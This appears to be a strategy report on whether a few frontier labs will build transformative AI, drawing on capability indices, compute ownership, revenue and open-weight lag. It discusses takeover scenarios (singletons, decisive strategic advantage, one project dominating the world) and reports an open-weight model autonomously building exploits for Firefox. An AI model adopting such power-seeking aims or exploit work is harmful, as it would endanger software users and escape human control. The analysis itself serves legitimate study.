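# Transformative AI from a Few Frontier Labs and What It Means for Strategy

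## What does it mean to say that a few labs will build transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Much of the planning for it assumes that a few developers, mostly the companies that lead the field today, will build it and make the decisions that matter most. This is the concentration assumption. People who hold it often also expect the technology to arrive within a few years. Someone can expect development to be concentrated without thinking that this is good, and may even dread it.

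### The terms

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Applying this definition takes a lot of judgment, so he added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of three ways. It could be able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could be able to do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could advance far enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

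Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. A company could train a system that passes the jobs test while the economy is much the same as the year before. The transition would then depend on who used the system and for what.

Transformative AI is a broader term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, or superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain. A system might transform the world by speeding up scientific research even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people new to the definition misunderstand it. In everyday business talk, "transformative" describes changes far smaller than an industrial revolution.

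A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Most of these "labs" are companies that sell products. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability rather than by a threshold of model size or computing power, and lets the boundary shift as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts an organisation as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing frontier model can do, but not if it only builds someone else's model into its product.

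Most organisations cannot afford to develop cutting-edge models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that developing one costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. Much of the money goes on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. Organisations without such sums can still use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. However, access to these models does not give an organisation the means to train the next one.

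A timeline is the time someone expects to pass before AI reaches a stated level. Karnofsky's 2016 timeline was loose, giving at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years; a short timeline today means a few years. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) distinguishes a hard takeoff, fast enough to rupture history, from a soft one, in which progress is incremental and machines don't improve themselves in an exponential cycle. People usually imagine a hard takeoff happening through automated AI research, in which AI systems design, test and improve AI systems, the improved systems do the same work faster, and so on. Second Thoughts wrote that 2026 seemed to be the year AI began to speed up its own development, citing among other evidence Google engineers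 who feel hampered without Claude Code, a programming tool made by Google's rival Anthropic.

### Four claims in one

The concentration assumption contains four claims:

1. *Fewness.* Only a few organisations are at the frontier.
2. *Continuity.* The organisations that matter when transformative AI arrives will mostly be today's leaders.
3. *Lag.* Followers trail by long enough for the leaders' choices to count.
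4. *Lab control.* People inside the labs make the decisive choices, rather than governments, chip suppliers or users.

Any one of these four claims can be false while the other three are true, and a plan that depends on one may not depend on the others.

The "few" part of the claim would be false if many more developers reached the frontier. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts Baidu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and 01.AI in China and Mistral in France among the frontier labs, alongside the American companies. If all of them caught up with the best, the frontier would have a dozen or so developers. These developers are all prominent today, and each would still be well ahead of everyone else and decide for itself what to build, but an agreement between two or three chief executives would no longer achieve much.

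The group of leading labs has already changed once within ten years. When Karnofsky listed the major, heavily funded labs that had started since 2010, he named DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Baidu's Silicon Valley lab, Vicarious and OpenAI. Anthropic did not exist yet. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* dates its founding, along with those of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, to between 2021 and 2023. By the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts ranked Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies setting the pace. A strategist in 2016 could have correctly expected a small group of leaders and still had no plan for one of the top two.

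The leading companies can change, though, while many of the people stay the same. One of the three technical advisers whom Karnofsky consulted most for that essay was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the people across the frontier organisations as a small and dense network, and traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain. This claim is sweeping and probably fits the American companies better than the Chinese ones. A plan that relies on personal trust may therefore survive a change in the leading companies that would ruin a plan built on one company's policy.

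DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an example of a follower with a short lag behind the leading labs. Early in 2025, it produced a model with reasoning abilities close to the best. Ali Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes this as proof that today's leaders cannot rely on superior resources to protect their position. The length of the lag matters if a leading lab withholds a dangerous capability. If followers need two years to match it, the decision delays the capability's spread by two years. If they need six weeks, the delay is very short, even if there are only a few leaders and they fully control their own models. The example supports a weaker conclusion than Dasdan draws, because DeepSeek matched a level that others had already shown to be possible, which is easier than getting there first, and his source for its training efficiency is the company's own report.

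How long a lag must be to matter also depends on the takeoff. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which summarizes a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that in some of his historical examples the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead. Rivals can ordinarily tolerate a lag of that length. But if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts only slightly behind may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

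The claim that labs will control transformative AI is the one a government could make false without changing anything else. Bostrom distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it, and thought that large powers might want to monitor the people involved or take charge if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent. A single American project, the Manhattan Project, built it several years ahead of any rival country, and the president, not the scientists, decided how to use it. In the discussion below her summary, Grace remarked that the United States might have dominated the world with the bomb, but that any small group within the project would have found it hard to do so.

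Suppliers and customers can also weaken lab control, though less dramatically. Developers control the basic nature of a system's capabilities and behaviour, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* concentrates on them, but they may still depend on others for the machines to run it. In 2026, according to Second Thoughts, Anthropic was taking over a data centre that xAI had built but could not use. Grace noted that once a company sells adapted versions of its AI to a wide range of organisations, its AI may be everywhere while the agents act on behalf of much of society.

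### From one dominant power to named companies

The older debate was about how many powers would remain, not about particular companies. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

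*Superintelligence* (2014) framed this as a question of whether one AI project would get far enough ahead to dictate the future or several powers would go on competing. The argument for a single winner depends on the size of the gap between projects. If the gap is big enough, the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination, and it may use that advantage to form a singleton. A faster takeoff widens the gap, and the spread of ideas between projects narrows it.

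Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a guest section of Grace's summary that new technologies normally spread, because a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined and usually gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that this estimate was too high, since a project would only need to overpower the right part of the world, such as its armies. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also described another route, which he thought unlikely but worth considering. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with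 90%.

The concentration assumption is a stronger claim than Bostrom's single-winner scenario about who will build transformative AI, but a weaker one about the outcome, because a few labs could build it without any of them coming to rule anything. Bostrom left open the possibility that a small team might complete the work if enough of the necessary insights became public, and that a project designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace.

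From 2022 some planners took up an exercise called nearcasting, which asks what to do if transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one. One such scenario has a fictional company, Magma, that believes it can build the technology within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy it. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a later plan for a company of the same name, before and after AI speeds up the software side of AI research by a factor of, say, three. Magma embodies most of the concentration assumption: it is a major company of the present kind, it has a lead long enough to spend on safety, and its managers decide how to spend it. (The nearcasting scenario does add an outside body to track such projects, so their freedom is not complete.)

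Second Thoughts named OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI, and said that Google, Meta and xAI had spent heavily without keeping up. Such rankings go out of date quickly. The same article says Anthropic pulled ahead over the winter of 2025–26 and OpenAI caught up a few months later, and it warns against dismissing Google.

The older contrast is still used alongside these company-by-company plans. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a race to build the first self-improving AGI and cripple rivals who may be only slightly behind. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner treats states, not companies, as the main rivals, with China on one side and the free world on the other.

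### Which actors to count

Some people who call AI development decentralised are counting more than the organisations that could train transformative AI. Dasdan calls it "fundamentally decentralized" and describes a large and growing number of participants, including labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities. This count is reasonable for his purpose, which is to explain why an agreement to slow down is so hard to reach. He models AI development as a game in which every player gains by speeding up, whatever the others do. The list of organisations that could train the first transformative system is much shorter. A university department, for example, can publish a method that helps everybody but cannot pay for a model that costs billions.

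*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* describes a globally distributed ecosystem of frontier labs that includes Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which specialise in image generation. Neither would count if the frontier were restricted to general-purpose models, but both could under the definition in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which also includes specialised domains. One Second Thoughts article gives both a broad count, of hundreds of start-ups that have each raised $100 million or more, and a narrow count, of two companies that set the pace, and the two counts are consistent.

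A better count would still leave two objections. DeepSeek develops general-purpose models, so Dasdan's argument from its success still challenges the claim about lag, whether or not he should have included universities. And if Aschenbrenner is right that the contest is between states, we may learn little from the number of companies about who will make the decisions.

Anyone who accepts the concentration assumption has a short list of people to persuade, regulate, join or monitor, and most of them work at a handful of companies. If one of its four claims is false, the list must also include more companies, or newcomers, or fast followers and the publishers of open-weight models, or the governments, suppliers and users who actually hold the power attributed to the labs.

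## How concentrated is frontier AI development today?

Three companies have built every record-setting model since March 2023. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, and only Google is in both groups. Two companies earn about half of generative AI revenue, and one country has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. These are all fair measures of concentration, but their results differ, and none is enough to test all four claims in the concentration assumption.

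### Capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch scores only models with results from at least four benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

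Epoch AI's scores published by 1 September 2026 include eighteen successive record holders, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI made thirteen of them, Anthropic three and Google two. No other developer has held the record, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of it in July 2025, well inside the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra later retook the record for OpenAI with a score of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic regained it with Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November 2026 and scored 174. Anthropic's lead may be brief, since Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

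Most models hold the lead only briefly. The two longest runs in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) were GPT-4's, at about a year, and OpenAI's o1's, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has passed from one model to another 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. This turnover overstates the competition between companies. Only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different company, partly because OpenAI often overtook its own models.

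Many of the margins were also too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, but a typical recent score could be off by about three points either way. Epoch has since changed its statistical method to estimate the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A 72% chance is a modest lead, so anyone naming the best company in October 2026 could easily have been wrong.

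The list of record holders also leaves out developers that came close. The table below gives twelve developers' best scores as of 1 September 2026, before Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The last column converts the gap into months at 14 points a year, a rate explained below.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
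| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | under 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 11 |
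| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 14.7 | 13 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17 |

Two companies were clearly in front, which agrees with the Second Thoughts ranking in the previous section. The next six developers, three American and three Chinese, were within about two points of one another, too close to tell which was third. Google, a former record holder, was in this second group, though its best model at that date came from its cheaper Flash line.

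The table also helps settle how many labs count as frontier labs. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* put Moonshot, MiniMax and Mistral in the same category as the American leaders. On these scores, Moonshot belongs there, but MiniMax is about a year behind and Mistral nearly a year and a half. So "a few" could mean two developers if only the leaders count, or eight if developers up to half a year behind count too.

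### From points to months

The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is 174 − 169 = 5 points. Dividing this gap by the speed at which the frontier rises converts it into time, which is what strategists care about. Epoch AI measures that speed at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Its earlier analysis found about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then.

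- At 14 points a year, 5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or 4.3 months.
- At 15 points a year, 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 years, or 4.0 months.

Anthropic's lead was therefore worth about four months of progress at the usual pace. OpenAI could take more or less time than that to catch up, because the calculation uses the frontier's past speed rather than the follower's future speed. A follower may have a better model nearly ready for release, or may have run out of money. The calculation also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale and that both scores are exact. An error of three points would change the estimate by about two and a half months, more than half of the lead. Finally, the calculation compares publicly available models, and a lab may have had a model running internally for months before anyone outside could test it.

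The frontier does not always advance at its average speed. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by four months' worth of points a little over two months after OpenAI began to release Astra in early September 2026. Epoch's trend line gives about 168 for early November, with a 90% range for the next record of up to about 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues raise the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but they note that this is a single result.

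A second way to measure a lag, which needs no assumption about speed, is to look up when a leader first reached the follower's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July 2026, scored 157.3 points. The record had stood at 156.2 in early February and reached 158.6 in early March, which puts Kimi K3 between four and five and a half months behind. The division gives 4.4 months for the same model, so the two methods agree reasonably well here, though they don't always, as the figures for open-weight models will show.

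### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most of the companies that own the world's AI compute don't have the best models. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which run the biggest fleets of data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Lower figures for the same companies are consistent with this estimate. The often-quoted 63% is for the first quarter of 2024, while "over two-thirds" and "over 70%" are looser wordings of the 71% estimate.

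Google had the equivalent of around 5 million H100 chips, about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was in TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. But owning chips has not been enough to produce a frontier model. Oracle has no model in the capability data, and Amazon's best there is Nova Pro, from December 2024, which scored below the original GPT-4.

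OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, so Google supplies one of its two strongest competitors. xAI has also become a supplier. Anthropic took over the Colossus 1 data centre from xAI this year and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of a second one. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

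Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by taking the sales that chipmakers report and dividing the chips among buyers, using company disclosures, press reports and public analyst research. It converts each type of chip into H100 equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median, usually with a 90% range. For Google's TPUs, that range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents. Peak speed is a rough guide to what a chip achieves in practice, and chipmakers may record a sale weeks or months before the chip runs in a data centre.

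Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but estimates of the labs' share depend heavily on how long chips take to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

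The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest. The company disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Dividing its reported $16 billion spending on cloud compute by plausible rental prices gives a similar answer. The evidence on Anthropic is contradictory. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, around 70% of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. A competitor's memo isn't a strong source, and the estimate of "1 million or more" H100 equivalents for Anthropic is suitably vague. xAI probably had 600,000 to 700,000.

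The three frontier labs outside Google and Meta together have between 20% and 30% of the compute in operation, depending on the installation delay. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but they also use their chips to rank posts and advertisements, and Google rents many of them out. A working guess is that each company's frontier lab had about half of its compute, or 15% of the world total between them. That brings all five labs to between 35% and 45%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that compute could add another 5 percentage points, which would bring the top of the range to half the world total. "Under half" is therefore a best guess, and the report describes its figures for the labs as more tentative than Epoch's standard work.

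Epoch AI has published regular estimates for the same five labs since September 2026, with a 90% range for each (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Epoch expects the leaders' share to rise.

More than half of the world's AI compute was used for something other than frontier AI. Much of it runs recommender systems, smaller developers' models, or models for images, biology and robotics, so it isn't evidence of a hidden rival as large as these labs. But its owners could in principle switch some of it to frontier AI, so the number of organisations that could build frontier AI may be larger than the number of labs building it today.

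### National shares

Epoch AI attributes every model at the frontier since 2023 to the United States, though Google DeepMind is partly British. In data through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The compute figures are much more lopsided, but the three for China appear to conflict.

By the end of 2025, mainland Chinese customers had bought just over 5% of the leading AI chips, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. This figure excludes smuggled chips and any foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

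About 10% of AI chips have ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure is based on customs records and domestic production since 2022, so it includes chips that China makes itself. These shares show where chips ended up, not who owns them.

In an older Epoch AI dataset, for May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of known large AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's data up to July 2025, warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound.

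Smuggling may explain some of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of the country's total compute. Adding it to the chips that Chinese companies bought openly would raise their share to 8% or 9%. Customs data may already capture part of this trade. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The 5% and 10% shares also cover different periods and define "Chinese" differently, so they shouldn't be expected to match.

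Chinese developers have done more with their chips than any of these figures for their share of compute would suggest. In September 2026, three of them were in the group of six behind the leaders, alongside Google, which owns several times as much compute as all Chinese companies together. Compute shares alone would make the American lead look far safer than it is. They may be a better guide to how many customers a company can serve, since running models for users also takes compute.

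### Revenue

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026 and Anthropic's at $65 billion by the end of July. Their combined $105 billion would be a little over half of the generative AI market, which the research firm Exponential View puts at nearly $200 billion.

None of these figures is audited. Both company figures are run rates, which extrapolate a recent period's revenue to a full year, so for a fast-growing company they are much higher than revenue over the past twelve months. The Anthropic figure comes from a press report. The market size is one firm's estimate, and a small change in what counts as generative AI would move the share several points up or down.

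Revenue also understates Google's and Meta's positions in AI, because neither company sells all of its AI as a separate product. Both credit AI with recent growth in their advertising, but outsiders can't tell how much of that money to count as AI revenue. The gap with China is starker, though the figures are no better audited. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

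Revenue is some evidence that today's leaders will stay ahead, since it pays for the compute that the next model needs. But the lead in revenue has also changed quickly. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion by the end, when OpenAI's was much higher. By the following summer, Anthropic's was more than 50% higher than OpenAI's.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

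How far the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed models shows roughly how long a capability stays with the companies that developed it. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months.

They also give the gap as 8 points, which is hard to reconcile with four months. At 14 or 15 points a year, 8 points take between six and seven months. They compare the gap with the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. One probable reason for the mismatch is that the frontier rises in jumps. Two OpenAI models raised the record by 5.5 points between early February and late April 2026. An open-weight model could match a closed model only a few months old and still be far behind the newest one.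 The four-month figure therefore makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier. For a planner who wants to know how far they trail the best available model, rather than how recently the best model was at their level, the 8-point gap is the better measure.

The measured gap can also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cut it to about 5 points in July. By November the record was almost 17 points above Kimi K3's score, which is more than a year's progress on the usual trend. That comparison is unfair to open-weight models in general, because other developers had released newer ones by then.

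The lag in a particular skill can also be shorter or longer than an average over many benchmarks. In cybersecurity, one test from November 2026 suggests that open-weight models are close enough to the frontier to matter. Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the published security fixes for Firefox, which show an attacker what was wrong with versions that people still use. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human input, but failed to do the same to Chrome. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos Preview, then available only to selected partners, could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Finding an unknown flaw is harder than exploiting one that a fix has already revealed, so the seven months between these events don't measure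 the lag. But a company that withholds a model to keep such skills from attackers can't count on years of delay.

| Measure | Value | Date | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that have held the capability record | 3: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | March 2023 to November 2026 | Fewness, continuity |
| Developers within 8 points of the best model, leader included | 8 | 1 September 2026 | Fewness, lag |
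| Gap between the top two companies | 5 points, about 4 months | November 2026 | Lag |
| Median time a model holds the record | About 7 weeks | February 2024 to mid-2026 | Lag |
| AI compute owned by five hyperscalers | About 71% | End of 2025 | Lab control |
| AI compute used by the five best-supplied labs | Under half (tentative) | End of 2025 | Fewness, lab control |
| AI compute that landed in the United States | 72% | 2022 to October 2026 | Lab control |
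| AI compute owned by Chinese companies | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Continuity, lag |
| AI compute that landed in China | About 10% | 2022 to October 2026 | Continuity, lag |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of generative AI revenue | A little over half (unaudited) | August 2026 | Fewness, continuity |
| AI revenue of six leading Chinese firms, relative to OpenAI and Anthropic | About 10% (unaudited) | October 2026 | Continuity |
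| Lag of Chinese models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | 2023 to end of 2025 | Lag |
| Lag of open-weight models | 4 months on average; 8 points | January to May 2026 | Lag |

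## Will the frontier stay in the hands of a few developers?

The cost of being first to reach a new level of AI capability rises about threefold every year, which keeps the number of frontier developers small. Reaching the same level second costs far less, and that cost keeps falling, so more organisations can follow. Both trends can continue together for years, with a few labs at the frontier and a growing number of others some months behind.

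### Why high fixed costs favour a few firms

Developers spend a lot before their first sale. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of cost. Pre-training, which creates the general model, is a large one-time cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular application, costs less but is repeated for each application. Answering a customer's question then costs very little. If pre-training costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers must recover $100 from each, while a company with 100 million must recover only $10. This economy of scale lets the bigger company undercut the smaller one or put the difference into its next model. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because the same model can copyedit, plan holidays and find errors in code, which spreads the cost over many industries.

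Development costs limit how many companies can survive. Suppose customers pay developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. That is enough for six companies that each have to spend $10 billion a year on development, but for only two if each has to spend $30 billion. Korinek and Vipra argue that as frontier models get more expensive, the market moves towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. A growing market can support more companies, and in 2024 they couldn't tell whether the market or development costs would grow faster.

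So far, revenue has kept up with spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. You and Bye report that the two companies' combined revenue run rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. The outlook is worse for a third company that has to match their spending without their revenue. Google and Meta can fund it from advertising, but a start-up has to raise the money from investors.

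Extra use of an AI model costs more than another copy of a software program, because serving twice as many customers takes a lot more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and the other half for research and training. The fixed costs are still high enough to keep most newcomers out. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which relies on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, and the same reports put its spending on training models at $4.1 billion.

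Success also feeds on itself. Revenue pays for compute, which makes better models possible, which bring in more revenue. Researchers prefer to work where they will have plenty of compute and able colleagues, so newcomers have to pay extra to hire them away. Customers' conversations provide training data, although Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of improvement, and it may even help the follower more if extra data quickly loses its value. Google, Meta and xAI can train on material from their own platforms. Other sources are closing, and by 2024 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can partly replace such data with text that models generate, but that takes compute, which the leaders have. (A lab's better models may also help it build the next ones, and this feedback could outweigh the rest if AI research becomes automated.)

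Frontier AI mostly lacks one force that made social networks so concentrated. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Customers can switch to a better or cheaper model, though many don't. In 2024 competition was so fierce that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. This is weaker evidence against future concentration than it looks, because many digital platforms also lost money for years before most companies gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

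### Could two labs take most of the world's compute?

Epoch AI offers what it calls a naive illustration of how quickly the leaders' share of compute could grow. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together use 20% of the world's AI compute, the top of Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025, and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, reaching 20% × (4/3)^*t* after *t* years.

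| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% | 112% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would exceed 100% in the sixth year, so the growth has to stop by then.

Epoch expects the pace of building chips and data centres to limit how fast the two labs can grow. Their compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while they can take a larger share from other users. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

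Rivals would probably stop the two labs sooner. If Google kept its quarter of the world's AI compute for itself, and Meta kept the tenth it held at the end of 2025, nobody else could get more than about 65%. Google rents chips to Anthropic, but it is unlikely to leave its own lab short of compute to do so. Voters may also slow the construction of data centres. According to an opinion article in The Indian Express, *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet*, governors and governors-elect in nine states have imposed or promised pauses that stall 41% of planned American capacity.

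Small changes in the growth rates greatly change the labs' projected share. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year. If that growth continued and both labs' compute tripled annually, in line with OpenAI's spending, their share would rise from 20% to 41% in five years (20% × (3/2.6)^5). If their compute quadrupled annually, in line with Anthropic's spending, they would have all of the world's capacity in under four years. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, since the prices of buying and renting chips change. The illustration is good evidence that the leaders' share can rise quickly, but it doesn't reliably show where the rise will stop.

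Even if the two leaders held an 84% share, other developers would still have plenty of compute in absolute terms. In the illustration, the world total triples every year, so it grows 243-fold in five years. The remaining 16% would then be about 38 times as much compute as the whole world had at the start. Other developers could use it to reproduce today's best models many times over, but the two leaders would have five times as much compute for building something new.

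### The price of coming second

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. It can be fast because the follower knows that the goal is reachable and often has some idea how to reach it. The follower can also skip many of the experiments the leader ran, including ones that failed. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent most of its research compute on experiments and other research rather than on final training runs.

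Estimates of the rate differ widely, so the table below compares several. For each, it shows what a capability that cost $1 billion would cost a year later, which is $1 billion divided by the rate if the price of compute stays the same. The last column shows the lag for a rival that always spends a tenth as much as the leader, if both budgets triple every year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost one year later | Rival's lag |
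|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333 million | 13 months |
| 6-fold | $167 million | 10 months |
| 16-fold | $63 million | 7 months |
| 60-fold | $17 million | 5 months |

At the slowest rate, most start-ups still couldn't afford the capability after a year, but at the fastest rate, a moderately successful one could.

A low rate would be reasonable if followers gained only from better algorithms, and a much higher one if they could also use better data and a rival's outputs. As a rough check, Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% within 20 months of releasing GPT-4, or about 4.5-fold a year. But that was the price of using a model, not of training one, and part of the drop may reflect competition reducing OpenAI's profits rather than its costs.

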